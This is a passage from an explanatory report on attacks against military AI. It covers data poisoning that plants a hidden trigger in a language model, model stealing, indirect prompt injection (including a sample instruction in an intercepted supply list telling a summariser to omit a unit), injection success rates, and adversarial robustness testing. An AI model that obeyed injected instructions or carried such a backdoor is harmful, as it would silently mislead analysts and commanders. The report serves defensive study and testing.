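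Adding clean data can even make a poisoning attack more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026). In one experiment, they further trained a network that could already read handwritten digits. The training set contained 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. When the researchers then put the patch on test pictures of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network called 9.8 per cent of them 7s. When they repeated the training with 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 added, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. Without the patch, it was at most 0.3 per cent. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, instead of more 0s to 4s, lowered the figure to 6.2 per cent, so the size of the training set did not cause the rise.

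The likely reason is that the poisoned pictures are ambiguous. Every 0 to 4 in the first training set had both the patch and the label "7", so the network could link the label to the shapes or to the patch. The clean pictures show that the shapes alone do not mean "7", which leaves the patch. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

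*S* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*m* + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*))

Here *m* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

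A language-model experiment with the same numbers of examples gave a similar result. The poison was 5,000 lists of numbers, which a model told to answer only in German had written in reply to a user called Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. A model trained on these lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time, but never answered other users in German. No training example contained a German word, so a search for suspicious text would have found nothing.

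A buyer who trains a trial model on each supplier's data separately could therefore approve a batch that creates a backdoor once it is mixed with the buyer's own clean pictures. Testers also need to examine the model trained on the final mixture. But the digit experiment is less alarming than the language one. Its poison had visible patches and wrong labels, which a person could spot. Even without the clean data, the patch made the network misread 0s to 4s as 7s almost every time, and the clean pictures only spread the backdoor to other digits. All the experiments used small models and poison that the researchers made themselves, so it is unknown how often this would happen in a military dataset.

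### Stealing a model

An attacker can steal a model through queries by submitting many pictures, recording the answers and training a new model to reproduce them. For the simple 10,000-pixel model that multiplies each pixel by a weight, 10,001 well-chosen queries that return exact scores are enough to calculate every weight. A deep network usually takes many more queries, and the copy is only approximate. Once the attacker has the copy, they can use it to prepare any number of attacks without querying the original again.

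Repeated queries can also expose some of the training data. The National Academies warn that this data can help an enemy find ways to make the model fail in the field, even without altering the model. For example, an enemy who learns that a detector's training set contained no snow can wait to attack until there is snow on the ground, when the detector is more likely to fail.

An enemy can rarely query a model on a closed military network, and the National Academies consider attacks that need unimpeded access to a model unlikely to be practical against protected systems. Capturing equipment gets around much of that protection, because a drone that has to find targets without a data link must carry its model on board. An enemy who can read the drone's memory gets the model's exact parameters. If encryption prevents this, the enemy may still be able to query the running software without a network's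 safeguards.

Transfer tests by Mądry and colleagues showed that a copy closer to the target model produces a stronger attack. A copy also lets the enemy test a pattern at many angles and distances before painting a vehicle. However, a copy does not remove the physical difficulties, which weakened Du and colleagues' ground strips outdoors even though the researchers had full knowledge of the detector.

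The owner can replace a stolen model, but attacks developed using the stolen one may also work on its replacement if both were trained in similar ways. The National Academies suggest considering "battle reserve" models, presumably versions kept out of use until a war so that the enemy cannot study them beforehand.

### Does copying public models expose military systems?

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can copy the public AI models that underpin the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems. The method is distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". It works even if the teacher's parameters are secret. Elbaum considers distillation a major reason why Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones. On the Arena leaderboard, the gap shrank from 17 per cent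 in 2023 to 2.7 per cent.

This is a reasonable argument about losing a technological lead, since a rival with a similar model can build similar military tools, but it doesn't show that the American tools become easier to fool. A student model can give the same answers as its teacher while representing the input differently inside, and such differences sharply reduced the transfer of attacks in the artificial networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied. An attacker who copies a chatbot also learns little about a separate vision model trained on military pictures of tanks.

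The risk is more direct when a military tool passes text or images to a public model, but an enemy can already test attacks on that model by opening an account. With a distilled copy, the enemy can also keep those tests out of the provider's logs and calculate gradients for designing attacks. Models with downloadable weights are even more exposed, because the enemy can get the exact parameters without distillation.

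Elbaum proposes giving the Pentagon exclusive access to breakthrough models for a period before their release, then quickly adapting them with fresh data from the war zone. Exclusive access would delay an enemy's attempts to copy a model and practise attacks on it. Adaptation should make attacks computed on the public version less likely to work on the military one. But the enemy can stage what cameras in the war zone record, so the automated safeguards Elbaum wants for this process would also have to catch poisoned data.

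## What changes when the system is a language model or an agent?

A single sentence may be enough to mislead a language model, whereas a pattern meant to mislead a vision model has to work at different distances and in different weather. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a score for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train these models to follow written instructions, which an enemy can also write. A misled model can do more harm when it runs as an agent, because software then lets it use tools, such as a search engine or a network's security controls, and returns the results so that it can choose its next step.

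### Military uses

Most military use of language models is office work. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million people had used the GenAI.mil portal and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). Graham's weekly figure is higher, so the officials were probably counting different things. Staff have also used the portal to build 100,000 agents.

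Language models do more sensitive work in the Maven Smart System. CSIS describes tools that let analysts question the system in ordinary language, analyse documents they upload and build their own assistants. The models can also look for patterns in thousands of detections from vision models. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold speedup from computer vision, but this claim does not cover accuracy.

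The model behind these tools has been Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of the 2026 Iran campaign differ on how much it did. Cameron Stanley, speaking on the record in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, credited Maven with a part in the campaign's strikes and did not name Claude. The claim about Claude comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Post. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) relays their account that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, helped to find and rank targets. The Post also reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

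Some later accounts claim more than the Post reported. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets". But 1,000 is the number of targets struck, and the Post attributed the target suggestions to the whole system rather than to Claude alone.

Two other accounts give Claude a smaller role. In CBS News's *How the military is using AI in war*, a source familiar with Claude's military use says it mainly sifts and summarises intelligence reports while people run the targeting. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude coordinates Maven's other models and does not itself recommend targets. The Pentagon has not published how many strikes depended on Claude's output.

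IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* attributes a similar role to another model, Grok, citing the Pentagon's AI chief. That is hard to reconcile with CBS News's statement, early in the war, that Claude was the only large AI model running on classified systems.

The Army also wants agents that act. In October 2026 it chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for Project Griffin, a $2.6 million pilot, according to Harper's *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (2026). The planned agents will read data from the Army's network sensors and respond to intruders faster than a person could. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command already has other agents working on the Army's network.

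### What is a small change to a sentence?

The budget ε for attacks on pictures depends on a numerical scale, such as brightness. Words have no such scale, so no word lies halfway between "now" and "not". Testers can count changed characters instead, but the count doesn't reliably show how much the meaning has changed. Here are four changes to the report "The bridge is now open."

| Altered report | Characters changed | Meaning |
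|---|---|---|
| The bridge is not open. | 1 | Reversed |
| The brigde is now open. | 2 | Same |
| The bridge is now open. The cook is called Ivan. | 25 added | Same, with an irrelevant fact |
| Vehicles can cross the bridge again. | Nearly all | Roughly the same |

A budget of one character would allow the reversal and forbid the three harmless changes.

Testers can also use a separate network to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, then measure the distance between the lists. The budget then depends on which network the tester picked, and that network may place "now open" very close to "not open". People can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, but this is slow, and they disagree about borderline cases.

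Testers therefore often write several versions of a question that should all get the same answer, then compare the results. Suppose they ask 100 questions in five wordings each, and the model gets 80 per cent right. It may have answered the same 80 questions correctly in every wording, or it may have failed each question in exactly one of its five wordings. An analyst who asks once has the same chance of a right answer in both cases. But in the second case, an enemy who can influence the wording could make the model fail on all 100 questions. The second case also has an advantage for the analyst, because asking again in other words would often expose the error.

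The same prompt can also produce different answers, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Testers have to run one wording several times before they can attribute a difference to the rewording.

### How much do the answers vary?

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a fictional military crisis and asked for advice in free text. Even with the random choice of tokens switched off, prompts with the same meaning could produce recommendations that differed in substance. For most of the models, rewording the prompt could cause more variation than random token choice did. Because the models are now old, the study is better evidence that military testers should measure this effect than of how large it is today.

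Irrelevant text can also cause a language model to make mistakes. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added unrelated sentences to mathematics problems. A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The researchers found such sentences by an automated search on a cheaper model, and the sentences then worked on stronger ones. This is the text version of a transferred attack. The altered problem would look odd to a person but no harder.

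Part of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how testers score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared rigid scoring, such as requiring an exact match with the expected answer, with scoring by a language model that judged whether the answer was right. Results varied much less between wordings when a language model did the scoring. A wide spread on a benchmark may therefore mean only that the model phrased a correct answer differently. For an intelligence summary, it would be useful to measure how often rewording the request adds, drops or alters a fact, which exact matching cannot do.

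### An instruction in an intercepted document

Rewording, like natural shift, happens without an enemy, whereas prompt injection is deliberate. Suppose an analyst gives a model 40 intercepted documents and asks which units have moved. One document is a supply list with an added instruction for any software summarising the file to leave out the third unit. If the model follows that instruction, the analyst gets a clear, well-written summary with one unit missing.

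An agent can take in an attacker's instructions along with outside data such as emails, websites or code. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user types the instructions.

Ordinary software can prevent a similar attack. A database programmer can write a command in advance and leave blanks for the data, and the program treats whatever fills a blank as data, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such blanks. It receives the developer's rules, the analyst's question and all 40 documents as one sequence of tokens and processes all of it with the same parameters.

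Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train the model to prioritize the analyst's request over anything in the documents. But that priority is a learned tendency, like a detector's link between a vehicle's shape and the label "tank", and an unusual input can defeat it. Developers also can't just forbid the model to follow instructions in documents, because users often want it to. For example, someone who asks a model to fill in a form expects it to follow the form's directions.

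Injected text avoids most of the problems that weaken printed patterns, such as blurring when a camera views them from 120 metres up. Copying a file preserves every character, and translation usually keeps an instruction's meaning. Intelligence staff also spend much of their time on material that opponents wrote, which gives the enemy a way to reach the model. The enemy still has to get its document intercepted and chosen for analysis, usually without seeing how the model responds.

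The harm an attack can cause depends on what the model can do. A model that only writes summaries can mislead an analyst. If it can also open other files and send messages, an injected instruction could make it leak secrets. An attack could make a cyber-defence agent disconnect healthy computers and leave compromised ones connected. Intruders can attack such an agent through text they control, such as the names of files they create. Wayne Sok, an Army official responsible for defensive cyber products, warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed", according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026).

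### How often do hidden instructions work?

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to invent attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks in results from August 2026. When the model received the instructions through a tool, the rate was 3.77 per cent, about 75 times as high. Two related models, Terra and Luna, had rates of 3.32 and 2.94 per cent. The higher figures matter more for intelligence work because an enemy can write the documents the model reads but does not write the questions it is asked.

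These rates count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments. The chance of a real breach also depends on how many attacks arrive and what the agent can do.

An enemy can plant more than one document. The security firm Gray Swan measured the effect of repeated attempts on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.953ⁿ. The measured rates rose more slowly:

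| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The gap suggests that nearly every attack failed in some of the test situations, while attacks succeeded quickly in others. Even so, repeated attempts raised the chance of success from one in twenty to nearly two in three. Attacks on some rival models of the time had success rates as high as 92 per cent.

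Newer models resist attacks better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark. The system card for the later Mythos 5.1, a published account of the model's tests, describes it as Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Both results only rank models against each other, so some attacks may still succeed against the top-ranked model.

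A low rate also applies only to the attacks the testers tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The passage concerns tests of the model's general conduct, but the same reasoning holds for prompt injection. A state could spend months on one target and keep its best methods secret, although it would usually get less feedback than a tester. Military testers also have little time to write their own attacks, because the Pentagon requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release.

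### What Pentagon red teams have reported

The Pentagon has released only headline results from its red-team exercises on language models. In autumn 2024, its AI office and the non-profit Humane Intelligence tested three popular models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts took part and produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025).

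Volunteer participants wrote realistic requests about fictional patients. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the findings included demographic bias, but would not name the models (*CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*, 2025). The organisers had hidden the models' identities to prevent bias in the evaluation.

The exercise's 200 participants produced 800 findings, about four each, but the published results don't include enough information to calculate a failure rate. They omit the number of requests, a standard for what counts as a failure, and a check for duplicates. The exercise also drew on medical staff, whose expertise is in spotting bad advice. It provides useful evidence about ordinary errors in military medicine, but little about how well the models would resist a trained attacker who hides instructions in a patient's file.

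The AI office ran an earlier red-team exercise with a cash bounty in spring 2024, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. A bounty gives participants a reason to look for serious failures, but it can also encourage many reports of easy-to-find ones.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

No current training method makes a model ignore every hidden instruction, so designers can assume that some attacks will succeed and build the system to limit their effects.

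Restricting an agent's permissions is the most direct way to limit what a prompt injection can do. A model that summarises intercepted documents doesn't need to send messages, delete files or open unrelated folders. If its account lacks those permissions, no wording in a document can grant them. Army Cyber Command applies this idea by treating each agent like a human operator with a narrow job. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October 2026 that none of its agents had strayed, and that the command plans to relax the guardrails step by step. Each step would increase what a successful injection could do.

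Designers can also split the work between two models. One reads the untrusted document and may return only fixed items, such as a date and a place from an approved list. The other, which has the tools, receives those items but never the document. An injected sentence can then corrupt a date, but cannot pass a new command to the second model. This makes the system less flexible, because a fixed form leaves out anything its designers did not expect.

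The Army's requirements for Project Griffin include several controls of this kind. Administrators must be able to stop pending high-level actions within seconds and undo commands the agents have issued, and the system must keep a complete record of every action. Stopping an action helps only if somebody notices the attack in time, and undoing commands can reverse some damage, such as a disconnected computer, but not the leak of a secret.

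Another Griffin control, which uses confidence thresholds to determine how strongly the system responds, may be weaker. If the confidence score comes from the model, an attack that changes the model's answer can also raise that score, as computed perturbations did with handwritten digits.

Human approval is the remaining safeguard, and its value depends on what the person sees. An analyst who reads only the summary of the 40 documents cannot notice the missing unit. The analyst would have to open the supply list to catch it, which uses up some of the time the model saved.

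At the pace of the Iran campaign, reviewers have little time for each target. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day. A team of 20, about the size of the targeting cell in the Army exercises that CSIS describes, would have about 14 minutes of one person's time for each target if everyone worked 12 hours a day on nothing else. The actual number of reviewers is not public.

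### Do operators trust fluent answers too readily?

Kane and Chaudhry argue that people defer too much to articulate recommendations with exact coordinates. They don't test this on military operators, but experimental evidence supports the general idea. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants were not intelligence analysts, who have training and can consult other sources but also work under more pressure.

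Language models make errors often enough for misplaced trust in them to matter. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models invented facts in roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual queries. Those results date from 2025 and measure factual recall, which is a different task from summarising a supplied document, so they don't give an error rate for Maven.

A disputed example comes from the first day of the Iran war, when a strike on a girls' school in the town of Minab killed at least 175 people. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building had once belonged to the neighbouring military base, but that a fence had separated the two by 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that the military was targeting faster than it could check its data. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026)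 reports a related view from former officials, who said that the AI systems largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

That reading is plausible, but the case is weak evidence of deference to a language model. Out-of-date records caused mistaken strikes before the military had AI, and CBS News could not verify whether Claude played any part in this one. Critics also blame overreliance on AI for other civilian casualties, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Testing that claim would require records of what the software recommended, what the reviewers checked and how often they overruled it.

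Too little trust is also a risk. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators will bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, which would waste its correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers more accurately when the explanations reflected the model's own confidence. Such explanations could help analysts with ordinary uncertainty, but they offer less protection against prompt injection, because a model may follow a hidden instruction with high confidence.

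## How is robustness to small changes measured?

Operators' trust in a model should depend on how often it fails and under what changes. Testers measure this by altering pictures in a controlled way, running the model on them and counting the errors. The measured accuracy is a fair estimate for natural disturbances such as haze if the simulation is realistic, but only an upper limit for attacks, because a better attack might lower it. On one standard set of small pictures, the best listed defence gets about 74 per cent right under attack, while a model with ordinary training gets none right.

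### Deciding what to test

Testers of the tank-finding drone would first write down the mission conditions: the camera, the flight height, the season, the target vehicles and what counts as a correct detection. They would then choose which changes to test, including natural ones such as haze, blur and extra height. If the enemy can paint vehicles, the testers would also need adversarial patches, and if the enemy might get into the data link, they would need attacks that can alter every pixel.

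The mission should also determine the size of the changes tested. If weather records show that visibility in the valley drops to 2 kilometres on one day in ten, a test that stops at 5 kilometres leaves out days when the drone will fly. A pixel budget is harder to justify, since the common research limit of 8 steps in 255 does not correspond to any particular enemy's capabilities. Testers should choose the sizes before they see any results, because almost every model looks robust if the changes are small enough.

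*Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide presentation by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), warns testers that their starting metrics will not be the right ones. It also says they will almost certainly get the split between training and test data wrong the first time, and should save data for later. Developers who get repeated scores on the same pictures can tune the model to them, so a second round of testing needs pictures that nobody has used.

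CDAO develops shared test tools through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme. It says the programme is needed because many Pentagon testers know little about AI, tools are hard to scale across different missions and computer systems, and few tools recreate operational conditions. JATIC covers only model testing, beginning with image classifiers and object detectors. Some of its tools check the test itself, for example by looking for wrong labels in the data.

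### Accuracy against severity

For a natural change, testers repeat the test at several strengths and plot accuracy against severity. Here are made-up results for two tank detectors in haze:

| Visibility | Recall, detector A | Recall, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 92% | 97% |
| 10 km | 91% | 96% |
| 5 km | 88% | 90% |
| 2 km | 81% | 62% |
| 1 km | 66% | 21% |

If visibility is 10 kilometres on nine days in ten and 2 kilometres on the tenth, detector B finds more tanks overall than A, 92.6 per cent against 90.0. But a commander who needs at least 80 per cent on every flight should choose A, because B drops below that level somewhere between 5 and 2 kilometres. The commander can work out both results from the curve, but only the first from an average. Averages over several kinds of disturbance have the same problem. The *REOBench* classifier, for example, had a high average despite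 its weakness to motion blur.

JATIC's tool for producing such pictures is the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), from the software company Kitware. It alters existing pictures with sensor models, which use physical quantities such as a camera's height and the focal length of its lens to calculate what that camera would have recorded.

The simplest part is geometry. The width of ground that one pixel covers is

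pixel width on the ground = pixel width on the sensor × distance / focal length

With sensor pixels 5 micrometres wide and a 50-millimetre lens, each pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground at 500 metres and 20 centimetres at 2,000 metres. A vehicle 6.5 metres long therefore spans 130 pixels at the shorter distance and about 32 at the longer one. A sensor model can also blur the picture, because the lens and any vibration spread each point of light over neighbouring pixels. It can also add the grain that appears when little light reaches the sensor.

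Simulators commonly treat haze as a mixture of light from the scene and light scattered by the air:

recorded brightness = *t* × scene brightness + (1 − *t*) × haze brightness

Here *t* is the share of the scene's light that gets through the haze, and it falls exponentially with distance. For example, a tank of brightness 0.3 might stand on ground of brightness 0.5, in haze of brightness 0.8. When *t* is 0.5, the camera records 0.55 for the tank and 0.65 for the ground, which halves the contrast between them. Because the severity scale is physical, testers can compare it with a weather forecast, which they cannot do with "blur level 3".

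NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains that testers can run these changes through MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), a standard interface for evaluating models. Testers supply a model, a dataset, a metric and a change to apply, each in a fixed format. They can then replace haze with motion blur or an attack and keep everything else the same.

A simulator can only alter existing pictures, so it can blur a sharp one but cannot show a side of a launcher that the camera did not capture. Haze also depends on the distance to each part of the scene, which an ordinary photograph does not record. Testers can check the simulation by taking a few hundred pictures in real haze and comparing the model's accuracy with the curve at the same visibility. If the two disagree, the curve may still help rank detectors, but it is a poor forecast of their accuracy in the valley.

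### Scoring an attack

Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 clean pictures right. Testers then run several attacks on each picture within a fixed budget, and the model still gets 610 right under every attack. Clean accuracy is 92 per cent and robust accuracy is 610/1,000, or 61 per cent. The attacks succeeded on 310 of the 920 pictures the model had got right, so the attack success rate is 33.7 per cent.

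Some reports calculate the success rate over different sets of pictures. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines it over the whole test set. The 80 pictures that the model already got wrong then count as successes, because they need no change, and the rate becomes 39 per cent. A reader who compares 33.7 per cent in one report with 39 per cent in another could conclude that the models differ when the results are identical.

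The words "every attack" also make a big difference. One attack might break 200 of the 920 pictures and another 220, with 110 broken by both. The first attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 72 per cent, and the second alone 70 per cent. Together they break 310 pictures, which gives the 61 per cent. Attacks that fail on different pictures are therefore more useful in a test than several versions of the same attack.

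Unlike both of these scores, the smallest successful perturbation does not depend on the budget. For each picture, testers look for the smallest change that makes the model wrong. If *d* is the size of that change, robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of pictures with *d* greater than ε, so one set of measurements gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. For example, five pictures might have values of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 steps, where 0 means that the model was wrong from the start. Robust accuracy is then 60 per cent at a budget of 4 steps, 40 per cent at 8 and 20 per cent at 10.

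An attack may find a larger change than the smallest one that causes an error, but never a smaller one. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but not too low, barring chance and faulty test code. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this to save computation. It compares two defended models, one tested with up to 12,000 passes through the model per picture and the other with up to 4,000. The second model's robust accuracy curve is already lower everywhere, and more computation could not raise it, so testers can reject that model without finishing the test.

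Object detectors are harder to score because an attack may hide a tank, relabel it, move its box or add a box where there is no tank. Average precision combines these errors in one number, but a commander may care about only one of them. With patches on pictures of a Humvee, for example, precision collapsed while the detector still found nearly every vehicle.

### A worked test on drone pictures

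JATIC's library for attack tests is HEART, which IBM Research built on its older Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) with funding from the Pentagon's AI office. HEART's *DoD Tutorial* follows a fictional test engineer called Amelia who checks a detector for drones. She uses five pictures from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs, and a general-purpose detector that labels people, cars, trucks and other everyday objects. The score is mean average precision, which averages the average precision over all the types of object:

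| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 1.0 |
| Attacked pictures | 0.085 |
| Attacked pictures, compressed before detection | 0.274 |

Amelia's attack uses projected gradient descent, which follows the slope of the model's loss. In one attacked image, the detector reports people where there are none. In another, it misses many objects in the middle of the scene and labels signs and trucks as snowboards.

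She then adds a defence that compresses each picture as a JPEG, at a quality setting of 25 out of 100, before it reaches the detector. This removes much of the faint perturbation, as video compression does. The detector stops reporting snowboards and finds people, cars and trucks that it had missed under attack.

Amelia next tries an attack chosen to get past the compression defence. She puts a small round patch, at most 50 pixels across, near the corner of one 800-by-800-pixel picture. Compression removes less of a patch because it is a strong change in one place. HEART reports that several boxes disappear, based on visual inspection, but gives no score.

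The tutorial introduces the steps well, but its numbers are nearly useless as a measure of robustness, and would be even if it used more than five pictures. The detector gets a perfect score on the clean images because the code treats the detector's own confident predictions as the correct answers, so wrong predictions would also get a perfect score. Even before the attack, its labels for these street scenes include skis and a snowboard.

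The attack is also weak. HEART presents projected gradient descent as a way to learn the worst case, but the method gets its strength from taking many steps, and HEART's settings allow only one. That step changes each pixel by at most 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a third of the stated budget of 0.03. A score of 0.085 after such a mild attack shows how easily the detector's answers change, but it does not establish the worst case.

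The improvement to 0.274 is even harder to interpret. Ideally, Amelia would attack the detector and the compression together, but the software cannot compute slopes through the compression step. She therefore reuses the attack on the undefended detector, which assumes the enemy does not know about the defence. The published code also contains a mistake. When it is run in order, the second part replaces the stored reference boxes with the detector's answers on the *attacked* pictures, and the third part scores the defended detector against those. The two attack scores then use different reference answers and cannot be compared.

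The patch test has a similar flaw. After adding the patch, the published code draws the boxes the detector found in the clean picture instead of running the detector again. The illustrations may come from a different version of the code, but anyone who copied these steps for a real assessment could report a result that the patch did not affect.

### Weak attacks and hidden gradients

Even an experienced tester can get a false result from an attack with a good reputation. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on the same nine networks and allows each attack the same amount of computation. For each network, AttackBench records the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each size of input change, then scores each attack by how close it comes to those results. A score of 100 per cent means that no other attack did better at any size of change.

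Different versions of the same attack got very different scores. Auto-PGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26 per cent in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the loss function and the number of random restarts. HEART builds on ART, so Pentagon testers have a particular reason to check whether it has the same fault. It may not, since its developers may have corrected it and Amelia's attack is a simpler one. A sensible check is to run the library's attack on a public model whose robust accuracy is well established and compare the result with the established figure.

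Attacks can also fail because a defence hides the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel of the input to one of 16 brightness levels, 17 steps apart. A very small change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The model is no safer, though, because an attacker with a budget of 8 steps can still push nearly half the pixels a whole level in whichever direction does harm. To find that direction, the attacker runs the rounding as normal but ignores it when computing the gradient. The same method can work against JPEG compression.

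Testers can look for signs of a hidden gradient. If a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, the white-box attack is probably not working. Testers can also try a very large budget. An attacker who may change each pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture plain grey, so the attack has failed if accuracy stays high instead of falling to the level of guessing.

Random defences are particularly prone to this. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, describes defences that add noise to a picture and then use an image generator to clean it. They looked strong until other researchers computed the gradients correctly and ran the random steps enough times. They still failed when they took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. Habibi and colleagues' network also relies on randomness, so it deserves the same scrutiny. Its reported robust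 accuracy is higher than any score on the main public ranking, which does not list the network.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

An enemy who knows about a defence will design an attack to defeat it, so testers should do the same. Such attacks are hard to design well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the developers had already tried to adapt their own attacks. Developers have little incentive to find an attack that undermines their results. A separate team is more likely to find one if it has enough skill and time.

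DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) tried to teach developers how to test defences. Developers often believe a defence will stop many attacks, but then find that it fails when an attack changes slightly (DARPA, 2021). The programme's tools include Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable conditions, and APRICOT, a dataset for testing object detectors against physical adversarial patches. Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Armory and ART later became part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC).

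The toolkit also includes what DARPA calls "test dummies", defences from Google Research that use common ideas and are known to be broken. Trainees try to break them and learn which mistakes make a weak defence look strong. The dummies are also useful for checking a test procedure, because one that gives a dummy high robust accuracy will probably overrate real defences with the same weakness as the dummy.

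A tester who can break dummy defences may still fail against real ones. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measured how well AI agents could attack published defences without human help. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 per cent of 24 defences written for teaching but only 13 per cent of those in researchers' own code. The agent that did best on the researchers' code broke 21 per cent of those defences and 54 per cent of the teaching set. Those models are old, and newer ones may do much better. The gap still suggests that real code, which is longer and messier, makes testing harder in ways that short exercises don't capture. A tester or an agent may therefore fail to break a defence because the code is hard to work with, not because the model is robust.

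### The public ranking

AutoAttack is meant to make tests less dependent on the tester's skill. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of Auto-PGD, one attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and the black-box Square Attack. According to Talluri, when AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower than first reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

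RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published defences, and adds lower scores when somebody finds a better attack. These are some current figures for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps in 255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked, adversarial training with 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse, second-ranked | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
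| Stable Neural ODE | 93.7% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| *k*-Winners-Take-All | 79.3% | 18.5% | 7.4% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

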